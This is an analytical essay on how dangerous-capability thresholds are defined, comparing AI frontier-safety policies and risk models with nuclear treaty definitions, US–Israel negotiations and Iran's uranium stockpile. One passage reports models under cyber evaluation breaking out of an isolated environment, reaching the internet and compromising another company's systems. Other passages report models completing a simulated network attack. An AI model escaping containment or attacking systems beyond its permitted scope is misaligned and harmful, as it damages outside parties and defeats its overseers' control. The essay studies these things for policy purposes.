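# Component-level and system-level thresholds in definitions of dangerous capability

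## Components, systems and thresholds

A dangerous-capability threshold is a stated level of ability, in a weapon, a material or a computer program, at which a rule begins to apply. Arms-control treaties and export laws have used such thresholds for decades, while AI developers and legislators adopted them much more recently. Whoever drafts a threshold must decide whether it applies to a single part that contributes to a harm or to the whole system that can cause it.

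Suppose a country has a working nuclear warhead but no missile or aircraft that could carry it to a distant city. The country still has a nuclear weapon under the *Treaty of Tlatelolco*, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, because the treaty's definition leaves out any separable means of transport. A similar question is whether an AI model is a dangerous system if it can write working exploits (programs that use a flaw in other software to break into it) but runs on a computer with no network connection, so it has nobody to attack. Intuitions about the two cases probably depend on how hard the missing part is to get, since building a missile takes years and plugging in a network cable takes seconds.

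### The terms

A *component* is a part that cannot cause the harm alone but contributes to something that can. A *system* is a combination of parts that can cause the harm as it stands. For example, a car engine can't run anyone over unless it is in a car with wheels, fuel and a driver. With weapons, the missing part is often the *delivery system*, such as a missile, aircraft or artillery shell, which carries the harmful part to its target. What counts as a complete system depends on the harm in question. An engine running in a closed garage can cause carbon monoxide poisoning without the rest of the car.

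A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a rule, safeguard or prohibition starts to apply. A single part can cross a component-level threshold, whether or not the other parts exist. For example, a law might require a licence for any engine above a certain power, even one on a bench. A law covering any vehicle that can exceed 150 kilometres an hour would set a system-level threshold, because only the working car can cross it.

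Many thresholds rest on a *proxy*, a quantity used in place of a danger that is hard to measure. A fairground, for example, uses a child's height as a proxy for whether the safety bar will hold the child in. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes AI thresholds as a compromise between the property that should attract scrutiny and what people can measure in practice. The report found that, as of January 2025, AI-specific thresholds relied mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can count these operations before anyone knows what the model can do, which makes the measure useful early on, but the count doesn't directly measure the model's capabilities.

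An *AI model* is the trained network. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares the model to an engine, and defines an *AI system* as one or more models combined with other parts, such as a user interface or content filters, into an application people can use. In a shop's customer-service chat, the model is the network that produces the replies; the system also includes the chat window, the shop's standing instructions and any filter on the answers. For today's neural networks, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines the model as the architecture and its trained parameters, including the weights (the numbers fixed by training). It treats stored instructions and a database for looking up documents as parts of the system only.

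A *scaffold*, or harness, is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. If testers make little effort, a low score is poor evidence of the model's limits, because the same model may do much better with more elicitation.

A *safeguard* stops a capability from being used for harm without removing the capability. For example, a filter that blocks requests for malicious code leaves the model just as able to write it. *Uplift* is how much an AI model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using only the other resources they have. Measuring uplift requires a baseline, so *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, then has experts use proxies such as benchmark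 scores to estimate how AI changes that risk.

### Object, trigger and consequence

Calling a model "dangerous" can settle three parts of a rule at once without anyone noticing: its object (what it covers), its trigger (the level at which it applies) and its consequence (what someone must then do). For example, a licensing rule for heavy lorries covers lorries, applies above a stated weight, and requires the driver to pass an extra test. A legislature could change any one of these without changing the others.

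In AI policy, disputes about the object of regulation (what the law regulates) often look like disputes about the trigger (what brings the law into effect). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against regulating models, partly because frontier AI changes so fast that thresholds based on model characteristics soon become outdated. It proposes regulating companies instead. But a law about companies still needs a way to select them, and it could use the training compute of each company's largest model. The object would then be the company, and the duties might cover everything it does, but the trigger would still be a threshold on a model characteristic.

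Developers also differ in what triggers a threshold and what follows when a model crosses it. People who agree on every test score can therefore still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, or about what should happen if it has. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of three developers. OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, and the highest level refers in part to "a tool-augmented model". Google DeepMind's depends on the additional harm expected, so the same model could cross OpenAI's "High" level and not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 contained no cyber threshold, so Anthropic continued to test for cyber ability without committing to particular safeguards for particular results.

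### A pathway to harm as a chain of steps

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that in one study, non-experts with a frontier AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. The two studies measured different things, and the second result does not prove that the effect was zero. Still, a very simple model would predict a large gain on one step and no detectable gain on the whole task.

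Suppose a harmful outcome requires *n* steps, all of them necessary, and suppose that success at one step has no bearing on success at another. If *p*₁ is the chance of completing the first step, *p*₂ the chance of completing the next, and so on, the chance of completing the whole chain is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Take four steps with chances of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The product is 0.009, or slightly less than one success in a hundred attempts. Now a new tool raises the chance at the second step from 0.5 to 0.95. How much that matters depends on who has the tool:

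| The other three steps | *P* with the second step at 0.5 | *P* with the second step at 0.95 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.0171 | 0.008 |
| 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.365 | 0.693 | 0.328 |

The same tool multiplies the attacker's chance of success by 1.9 in both rows, but the absolute gain is about forty times larger in the lower row. The absolute gain is what matters for public safety, because over a thousand attempts the tool adds about 8 successes in the upper row and 328 in the lower. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm this way, multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success.

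The gain from improving one step equals the improvement at that step multiplied by the product of all the others, so how much a component matters depends on the rest of the system. If any other step has a chance of zero, even a perfect component adds nothing, just as the warhead with no means of delivery poses no threat to distant cities. A given improvement raises *P* most when it is made to the weakest step. In the upper row, adding the same 0.45 to the fourth step instead of the second would have raised *P* by about 0.04, five times as much.

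CSIS makes the same point using ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and the ladder is the money, expertise, materials and access the actor can use to reach it. A state already has most of these and a novice has few, so the same AI model can matter a great deal to the state and hardly at all to the novice. On this view, an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real constraint on some credible path to harm. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* gives a cyber example. If the feared outcome is an AI agent attacking a large corporate network on its own, a model that can only spear-phish (write deceptive messages tailored to one victim) is irrelevant. If the model also has even basic knowledge of exploitation and of moving between machines, the risk changes dramatically.

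### Where the multiplication fails

The formula treats each chance as a fixed fact about the attacker, but attackers can often buy what they lack. Suppose the attacker in the upper row hires a specialist who raises the third step from 0.2 to 0.9. The worth of the improvement at the second step then rises from 0.008 to 0.036, even though the tool hasn't changed. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) allows for part of this by splitting one step into the chance that the attacker gets access to the necessary capabilities and the chance of success given that access. An estimate of the chance of access can go out of date quickly if a market for those capabilities appears.

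A step may also have more than one route through it. An intruder can enter a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and needs only one of these to work. If the chances are *a* and *b*, and the routes are independent, the chance of getting in is

$$1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.3, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 0.58. An AI model that doubled *b* to 0.6 would raise that chance to 0.76, a gain of 0.18, while a test of the single skill would measure a gain of 0.3. Alternative routes make any one component less important and weaken rules that block only one route. Irregular therefore treats a threat as a list of combinations of capabilities, any one of which is enough.

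The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. If two steps each succeed half the time, the chance that both succeed is 0.25 if they are independent, but 0.5 if the same underlying skill decides both, because they then succeed or fail together. With four such steps, the chances are 0.0625 and 0.5. Multiplying gives the exact answer if each number is the chance of passing a step *given* that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones, which is how careful risk models define their numbers. The error comes from testing each skill separately and multiplying the scores.

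*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a related problem. An attacker can hardly fail at reconnaissance, so the success rate of that step is effectively 100% with or without AI, but good reconnaissance makes the later steps easier. A model that helped only with reconnaissance would therefore not raise that step's success rate, and analysts would have to look for its effect in later steps.

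A comparison by Anterola and colleagues shows how far such estimates can differ from test results. They multiplied the chances of success for each phase of a network takeover and got 0.084. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, a rate of 0.60. Anterola and colleagues treat the sevenfold difference as an open question and do not use the lower figure in their totals. Dependence between steps cannot be assumed to explain the whole difference, since the phase estimates came from a ransomware scenario with a different objective, and ten attempts is a small sample.

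In July 2026, according to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account, models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation in an isolated environment exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the internet and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. A risk estimate that multiplied "ability to write exploits" by "access to a network" as separate factors, and set the second close to zero, would have been too low, because the models used the first to gain the second.

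### Two kinds of error

A threshold can apply to something harmless or miss something dangerous, and where the drafters set it affects which error is more likely. A component-level rule that applies whenever the second step in the worked example reaches 0.9 covers both the well-equipped attacker, whose chance of success is 0.693, and the weaker one, whose chance is 0.0171. A system-level rule that applies when *P* reaches 0.1 does not cover the weaker attacker. But if that attacker then buys help that raises the last two steps to 0.9, *P* rises from 0.0171 to 0.693, and a regulator who tested the system a month earlier will have only the earlier, harmless result on file.

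Measurement also introduces errors. Anterola and colleagues propose that enhanced safeguards should apply once a model's rate of completing the 32-step attack is distinguishable from zero. To keep one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they would require the lower end of the rate's statistical interval to exceed zero. But with the interval they chose, the lower end exceeds zero after any success, so one lucky run would still be enough. One completion in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.0025. Requiring a lower end of 0.05 would protect against a fluke, but someone would have to justify choosing 0.05, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would not have triggered the rule. It finished 2 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03 to 0.56.

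A test that allows too few tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) can lead to the opposite mistake. Success on this attack rises with the number of tokens allowed and doesn't level off in the range measured. A model that fails all ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens might succeed with a higher one. Anterola and colleagues therefore include the token limit and the harness in the threshold. This makes results comparable between companies, but an attacker could still use more tokens than the test allowed.

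Even when a success rate is measured perfectly, evaluators must still decide how high it has to be for the capability to count as present. Irregular tests models on increasingly difficult tasks and defines the capability level as the difficulty at which the success rate falls to a preset value, such as 10%. An attacker with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A low cut-off therefore makes sense when an attacker can easily try again after failing, as is often the case when breaking into a server, but much less sense when each attempt uses up material that took years to produce.

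## Nuclear weapon treaties and the bomb without a missile

Latin American governments signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco in February 1967, just over four years after the Soviet Union shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. Each party agrees not to test, make, acquire, store or possess nuclear weapons, and to keep other countries' nuclear weapons off its territory. Article 5 defines the term "nuclear weapon".

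### Article 5, clause by clause

Under the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*, as printed by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a nuclear weapon must be "capable of releasing nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner". This excludes power reactors, whose operators control how fast they release energy. Because the requirement is capability, an untested bomb that could explode still counts as a nuclear weapon.

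The device must also have "a group of characteristics that are appropriate for use for warlike purposes". This condition depends on what the device is suited for, regardless of its owner's intentions. The treaty does not list the characteristics, but size and weight are plausible ones. The first American thermonuclear device, exploded in 1952, weighed more than 70 tonnes with its refrigeration equipment, and no aircraft could have dropped it.

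This condition caused trouble because Article 18 allows nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, which engineers at the time hoped would include digging canals and harbours. Parties may use devices "similar to those used in nuclear weapons" if they give notice, disclose the device's nature and expected force, and comply with Articles 1 and 5. But a device similar to a weapon presumably has the characteristics of a weapon, so it would count as one under Article 5 and be banned under Article 1. Brazil declared on signing that Article 18 let parties explode their own devices. The United States disagreed, arguing that the technology of a peaceful device could not be distinguished from that of a weapon, so Article 5 covered every nuclear explosive. Argentina and Brazil settled the question between themselves in 1991 by agreeing to give up all nuclear explosives for as long as no technical distinction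 was possible.

Article 5 excludes from its definition of a nuclear weapon any instrument for transporting or propelling the device, if it is "separable from the device and not an indivisible part thereof". A bomber is separable from its bomb, and a ballistic missile from its warhead, so a warhead counts as a nuclear weapon even without its missile. A government with bombers and long-range rockets but no warheads complies with the treaty, even if those bombers could easily carry a bomb.

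Banning the bomb but not its carrier seems sensible. Almost any large aircraft, including an airliner, can carry a nuclear bomb, so a ban on carriers would have covered air forces and airlines that nobody in the region meant to give up. A nuclear explosive, by contrast, has very few other uses. The drawback is that a party can build everything except the bomb, so limits on missiles and launchers have had to come from other treaties.

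A warhead in a bunker is a complete system for destroying the surrounding town, or any city someone can drive it to, but only a component of a system for striking another continent.

### Bombs in pieces

A bomb also has components. A government could keep the nuclear core in one building and the explosives in another, then claim to have no device "capable" of releasing nuclear energy. Tlatelolco has no clause on this, but the Treaty of Rarotonga, which Pacific governments opened for signature in 1985, does. Its definition, as printed in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Rarotonga Treaty Text*, covers any explosive device capable of releasing nuclear energy, including "in unassembled and partly assembled forms". Like Tlatelolco's, it excludes a means of delivery that can be separated from the device.

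Rarotonga also drops the condition about warlike characteristics. A device counts "irrespective of the purpose for which it could be used", so the treaty bans peaceful explosions too. The Federation of American Scientists' *South Pacific Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty (Treaty of Rarotonga)* describes its restrictions as exceeding Tlatelolco's for this reason. New Zealand's *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987* uses almost the same definition.

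The Treaty of Pelindaba (1996), which covers Africa, uses nearly identical words and also bans research on nuclear explosive devices. South Africa had built six nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s and stored the two halves of each in separate vaults, before dismantling them all and joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Pelindaba would have counted all six as weapons even while they were in storage, although on a strict reading of "capable" none of them would have qualified.

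Neither treaty specifies how many parts make up an unassembled device. A complete set of parts surely counts as one, but a set without its nuclear core is harder to classify. Because the core is the most difficult part to obtain, inspectors concentrate on quantities of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes).

### "Other nuclear explosive devices"

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, has many more members than the regional treaties but covers this point in much less detail. Under Article II, countries without nuclear weapons undertake not to manufacture or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", but the treaty does not define either term.

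The United States had to explain to its allies what the NPT's ban covered, because several of them, including West Germany, flew aircraft that would carry American nuclear bombs in a war. *Draft Articles of Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records that William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, discussed the definition of a nuclear weapon with the West German ambassador in January 1967. Washington told its allies that year, and later the Senate, that the ban applied to bombs and warheads but not to delivery vehicles, so the allies could keep their aircraft as long as the United States kept control of the bombs. On this reading, the NPT reaches the same result as Tlatelolco but has no clause on transport.

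The first American and Soviet drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 1965, covered only nuclear weapons. The two governments added "other nuclear explosive devices" during the negotiations because a device that can dig a harbour can also be used as a weapon. Without those words, a country could have built a bomb, called it an excavation tool, and complied with the treaty until it used the bomb as a weapon. Brazil and India objected that the countries that already had nuclear explosives were keeping a useful technology to themselves. The Brazilian government regarded the treaty as an "affront to Brazilian sovereignty", according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). In compensation, Article V promised other parties the benefits of peaceful explosions, which the nuclear powers would carry out for them, but no country ever used this provision.

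India's 1974 test showed why the extra words were needed. On 18 May, India exploded a plutonium device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had not signed the NPT, so the test did not violate it. But the plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States, and India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. Indian officials argued that they had kept the promise. Canada disagreed and suspended nuclear cooperation.

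A party to the NPT could not have made India's argument that its device was peaceful, because Article II applies whatever the purpose. Under Tlatelolco, the argument would have depended on whether the device had characteristics appropriate for war. It reportedly weighed about 1.4 tonnes, and India had not yet adapted it to any aircraft. Raja Ramanna, who led the project, said in 1997 that it had been a bomb. The countries that export nuclear equipment had already published guidelines in 1978 that required each buyer to rule out any nuclear explosive device, so a promise of peaceful use was no longer enough.

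| Treaty | Explosives for peaceful use | Bombs in pieces | Separable missile or aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco (1967) | Disputed | No clause | Excluded |
| NPT (1968) | Covered | No clause | No clause, excluded on the US reading |
| Rarotonga (1985) | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
| Pelindaba (1996) | Covered | Covered | Excluded |

### When manufacture begins

The NPT bans manufacture but does not define where it starts. Building a bomb takes years of work on designs, fissile material, explosives and electronics, and much of this work has civilian uses. Alva Myrdal, Sweden's delegate to the disarmament talks in Geneva, compared the process in 1966 to a ladder with many rungs, and thought that a ban on the final act of manufacture alone would apply only late in the process.

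The National Security Archive reports that near the end of the negotiations, some American officials similarly warned that countries could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the treaty, then withdraw and quickly acquire weapons. Withdrawal takes only three months' notice, so the treaty gives very little protection against a country that can lawfully get to within three months of a bomb.

Foster gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee the American answer in July 1968. He said that facts showing that an activity was meant to acquire a nuclear explosive device would tend to show a breach. Building a prototype would count as manufacture, and so would producing components relevant only to a nuclear explosive. Enriching uranium or stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme would not, as long as both were under international inspection.

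These criteria apply to individual parts of a bomb as well as the finished weapon. A part with no other use is by itself evidence of a breach. But few parts are so specialised. Oil companies use precise explosives, for example, and fast electronic switches have medical uses. Whether having such parts is a breach depends on their purpose, which a government can hide or deny. Other governments also didn't have to accept the criteria, since Foster was giving the American interpretation of a treaty that doesn't address the point. Within a year the State Department was considering a much looser interpretation for Israel.

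### What Israel promised not to introduce

Israel never signed the NPT, so its dispute with the United States was over the meaning of its own pledge. Since 1965, Israeli governments had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In the autumn of 1968, Israel was negotiating to buy 50 F-4 Phantom jets. Paul Warnke, the assistant secretary of defense who handled the sale, used the talks to ask Israel's ambassador, the former army chief of staff Yitzhak Rabin, what the pledge covered.

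On 5 November Warnke handed over a draft agreement. According to the minutes in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Rabin summarized its terms as requiring Israel not to test or deploy strategic missiles, not to acquire such missiles or nuclear weapons, to join the NPT, and to accept inspections. Three days later he returned with his government's refusal, saying Israel had not come "to mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel, not even for 50 Phantoms".

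The two men did agree on one definition that day. Rabin asked what counted as a strategic missile in the Arab–Israeli context, and Warnke replied that it was one that could reach the Arab capitals. "At least we have the same definition," Rabin said, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 8 November. They probably agreed easily because the range could be checked on a map.

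They did not agree about the bomb. At the next session, on 12 November, Rabin argued that a country introduced nuclear weapons when it tested one or publicly acknowledged having one. He presented this as a personal view based on his military experience, according to *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (Burr and Cohen, 2014). By his definition, an untested and unadvertised device was not a nuclear weapon for the purposes of the pledge. Warnke thought that possessing all the physical components was enough, even if they were in different rooms. Pacific governments wrote the same rule into the Treaty of Rarotonga 17 years later.

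*The Battle over the NPT*, from the National Security Archive, describes an exchange in which Warnke pointed out that the United States had never tested the Hiroshima bomb before dropping it. This is a good counterexample to the claim that an untested bomb is not a weapon, but it applies less well to Israel, whose reactor at Dimona produced plutonium. The Hiroshima bomb used a simple design that works only with uranium. Plutonium needs a more difficult design, which the Americans did test before using it. An officer might therefore reasonably hesitate to rely on an untested plutonium bomb, but that doesn't mean the bomb is not a weapon, and Israel's neighbours could hardly have planned on the assumption that it would fail.

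Rabin may have revealed more to Warnke with this argument than he intended. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) reports that Warnke later said he realised, on hearing this interpretation, that Israel already had the bomb.

The negotiators gave up on a joint text and exchanged letters, so that neither had to endorse the other's terms. Rabin's letter repeated the pledge and added a promise not to use American aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. In his letter, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, Warnke wrote that "physical possession and control of nuclear arms" would count as introduction. Rabin then telephoned, worried that the letter implied Israeli agreement, and Warnke changed its last sentence. Israel got its Phantoms, although the two sides had not agreed on what "introduction" meant.

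### Jericho and the second round

The Nixon administration reopened the question in 1969. By April, Joseph Sisco, a senior State Department official, suspected that Israel would follow a "last wire" approach, with every component ready and only final assembly and testing left to do. Rabin's definition, unlike Warnke's, would have allowed this.

Israel was also preparing to deploy Jericho, a missile with a range of about 300 miles. In the interagency study filed with Richardson's *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969), the Defense Department argued that Jericho was too expensive to be worth using with ordinary explosives, so other countries would assume it carried nuclear warheads. The practical result might be the same whether or not the warheads existed. The department therefore wanted Israel to give up the missiles as well as the bomb.

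The Pentagon's reasoning was the reverse of Tlatelolco's. Article 5 leaves out the missile because a missile without a warhead causes no nuclear explosion. The Pentagon treated the missile as evidence of an unseen warhead, and as dangerous even without one, because a frightened neighbour might strike first or seek its own bomb. The inference from missile to warhead was reasonable but not certain. At a meeting in June, the CIA's representative put the number of missiles at 11 and said that 10 of the 25 to 30 expected by the end of 1970 would reportedly have nuclear warheads. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, considered missile production a sovereign right, according to the Nixon Foundation, and proposed asking Israel only not to deploy the missiles.

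The State Department was more willing to compromise on the bomb. Its officials wanted Israel to sign the NPT with a tacit understanding that Washington would consider it compliant as long as it did not finish making an explosive device. They distinguished between maintaining the option to build a bomb and exercising it. This is hard to reconcile with what Foster had told the Senate a year earlier, since a country that has every part of a bomb except the last wire has surely produced components with no other use. The proposal would have brought Israel into the treaty but weakened the ban on manufacture for everyone else.

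In July Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, asked Rabin whether Israel would sign the NPT, whether "not introduce" meant "not possess", and whether Israel would refrain from producing or deploying Jericho. Rabin replied in October that Israel would not decide on the treaty until after an Israeli election and would not deploy missiles operationally for at least three years. On the pledge, he said that introduction meant "the transformation from a non-nuclear weapon country into a nuclear weapon country". Richardson told Nixon that this did not directly answer the question.

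Rabin remarked that his formula followed the language of the NPT, which made it even more ambiguous. The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so Israel could never become one under that definition, whatever it built. Rabin did not say whether he meant the formula in this sense, and Kissinger preferred to read it as a private acceptance of the treaty's main obligation, which is not to make or acquire a bomb.

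By then Nixon had refused to use the Phantoms as leverage. He met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on 26 September, and no written record of the conversation is available. Later documents suggest that she promised not to test a nuclear weapon or declare that Israel had one, and that the White House then stopped pressing, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel did not intend to sign the NPT. The White House also ended the annual American visits to Dimona.

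Rabin's definition let Israel build and keep a bomb while repeating its pledge and buying American aircraft. It also let Israel control the timing, since only Israel could decide to test or announce the bomb.

Warnke's definition gave the United States grounds for cancelling the Phantom sale, because his letter counted a breach of the pledge, as Washington understood it, among the "unusual and compelling circumstances" that allowed cancellation. But the United States would have needed proof of what Israel had in storage, and Israel had refused inspections. Seismographs in other countries can detect a nuclear test, so a rule against testing is much easier to enforce than a rule against possession, though it allows a country to keep an entire arsenal.

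Nixon and Kissinger settled in practice for something close to Rabin's line. "Public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself," Kissinger wrote in July 1969. An openly acknowledged Israeli bomb would have put pressure on Arab governments to respond and on Washington to explain itself. Secrecy let the administration cite Israel's assurance and avoid a confrontation. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, had warned that failing to press Israel would involve the United States "in a conspiracy" with it. In 1975, in response to a congressman's question, the State Department declined to say it was certain that Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced it did.

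## Iran and nuclear material as the threshold

Iran has had an inspection agreement with the IAEA since 1974, and the dispute over its programme has been about how much uranium it has and how long it would need to turn that uranium into a bomb. Washington's dispute with Israel was largely about the meaning of words, because Israel refused inspections.

Inspectors concentrate on fissile material, the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. A uranium bomb depends on uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Raising that share, known as enrichment, usually takes thousands of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapon-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235. Inspectors can also weigh and sample nuclear material and compare the results with the operator's records, but they have no comparable way to measure what a country's physicists know about bomb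 design.

The IAEA's safeguards consist of inspections, seals, cameras and accounts of nuclear material. Its safeguards glossary defines an "acquisition path" as the steps a state could take to get enough uranium or plutonium metal for one nuclear explosive. The path ends with the metal, so it doesn't include building the rest of the bomb or fitting it to a missile. The analysts who map the path don't judge whether the state wants a bomb.

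### Significant quantities and conversion times

"Enough" here means one *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The agency sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%. These amounts allow for material lost in processing, but they aren't adjusted for whether a state knows how to build a bomb.

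*Conversion time* is how long a state would need to turn its nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal and 1 to 3 weeks for pure compounds of highly enriched uranium, which would include the uranium hexafluoride gas that centrifuges use. Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 would take 3 to 12 months.

These estimates assume that the state has all the necessary factories, has tested its processes with substitute materials, and has already built and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. They leave out the time for moving the material, for final assembly and for anything afterwards. The agency in effect assumes that every other step will succeed, so a conversion time of two weeks doesn't mean that a country is two weeks from a bomb. Inspectors have good reason to be this cautious, since they can't see most of the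 other steps and would act too late if they guessed wrong.

### Breakout time and the 2015 deal

*Breakout time* is how long a country would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one device. It depends on how much uranium the country has, how enriched that uranium is, and how many centrifuges the country can run. Inspectors can check all of these, which makes breakout time convenient for negotiators. After producing the uranium, the country would still have to build a device and perhaps test it. A missile warhead takes longer because it must be small and light enough for the missile to carry and must survive the flight.

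Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States in July 2015. The Obama administration wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, and to keep it there for ten years. A year would give other governments time to notice a violation and respond.

The deal's limits followed from this target. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, run no more than about 5,000 centrifuges, and keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride. That much hexafluoride contains about 203 kg of uranium, of which 7.4 kg is uranium-235, less than a third of the 25 kg in a significant quantity. To produce that much, Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium, with far fewer centrifuges than before.

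Section T of the deal also restricted work on the bomb itself, covering activities that could contribute to designing a nuclear explosive. For example, Iran promised not to simulate nuclear explosive devices on computers, and not to develop certain explosive and diagnostic equipment without approval. These are also component-level rules, because they applied no matter how little uranium Iran had. But they were much harder to check. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said in 2017 that his agency's tools for verifying Section T were limited.

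President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, and Iran began abandoning its limits a year later. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists when inspectors last verified each commitment. They last visited the enrichment plant at Fordow on 10 June 2025, three days before Israel attacked. They last verified Section T, which contains Iran's promises about weapon design, in February 2021. For more than four years, inspectors kept a close count of the uranium at Iran's declared plants but could not check those promises.

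### Ten devices' worth of uranium

The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025, the day the Israeli strikes began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this. Taking the verified amount and assuming that all of it was at 60%, the number of significant quantities is

$$\frac{432.9 \times 0.60}{25} \approx 10.4$$

The full estimate of the stock equals 10.6 bombs' worth, at 25 kg of uranium-235 each. That is about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, the amount per bomb in The Media Line's *UN Report Says Iran Expanded Nuclear Stockpile Before Israeli Strikes*. Rafael Grossi, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs. He added that this did not mean Iran had one, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025).

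Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% had also grown by 32.3 kg in the four weeks since the previous count. At that rate, Iran would add another significant quantity about every five weeks.

The number of bombs this material represented depends heavily on the IAEA's unit, the significant quantity. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading it as the minimum needed for a bomb, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, compared with the IAEA's 8 kg. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an earlier proposal from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. Under the proposed values, Iran had about 85 significant quantities.

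The 20% cut-off also affects the count. Iran had another 184.1 kg of uranium enriched up to 20%, containing at most 36.8 kg of uranium-235. This material would count as about one and a half significant quantities at exactly 20% enrichment but only half of one at 19.9%, although the difference hardly matters to an engineer.

### How close Iran was in June 2025

Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented. In June, Trump said Iran was "weeks away" from a bomb. Sherman (2025) checked this claim for PolitiFact and found that Iran was close to having bomb-grade uranium, but that experts expected a launch-ready bomb to take anywhere from months to two years.

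Israel justified its attack by saying that Iran was approaching a point of no return. US intelligence had concluded that Iran was not actively pursuing a weapon and was up to three years from being able to produce one and deliver it to a target of its choice, according to four people familiar with the assessment (Lillis and Cohen, 2025, *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb*). A year later, Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* reported that US agencies had believed before the war that Iran could probably make enough bomb-grade uranium and build a bomb in three to six months.

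These estimates don't contradict each other, because they differ in what Iran would have at the end of each period. The shortest estimate in the table comes from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which told Congress in May 2025 that Iran's breakout time was probably less than a week.

| What Iran would have at the end | Estimated time, mid-2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon-grade uranium for one device | Probably under a week | Defense Intelligence Agency |
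| The uranium and a built bomb | 3 to 6 months | US agencies, in Arab News |
| A launch-ready bomb | Months to 2 years | Experts, in Sherman |
| A bomb it could deliver to a chosen target | Up to 3 years | US intelligence, in Lillis and Cohen |

All four could be right. Iran could have been days away from having the material for a bomb and still years away from having a nuclear missile, so a speaker's estimate depended on which of these worried them. Gabbard's statement that Iran was not building a weapon was compatible with both estimates, because it was about what Iran was doing, not how long the work would take.

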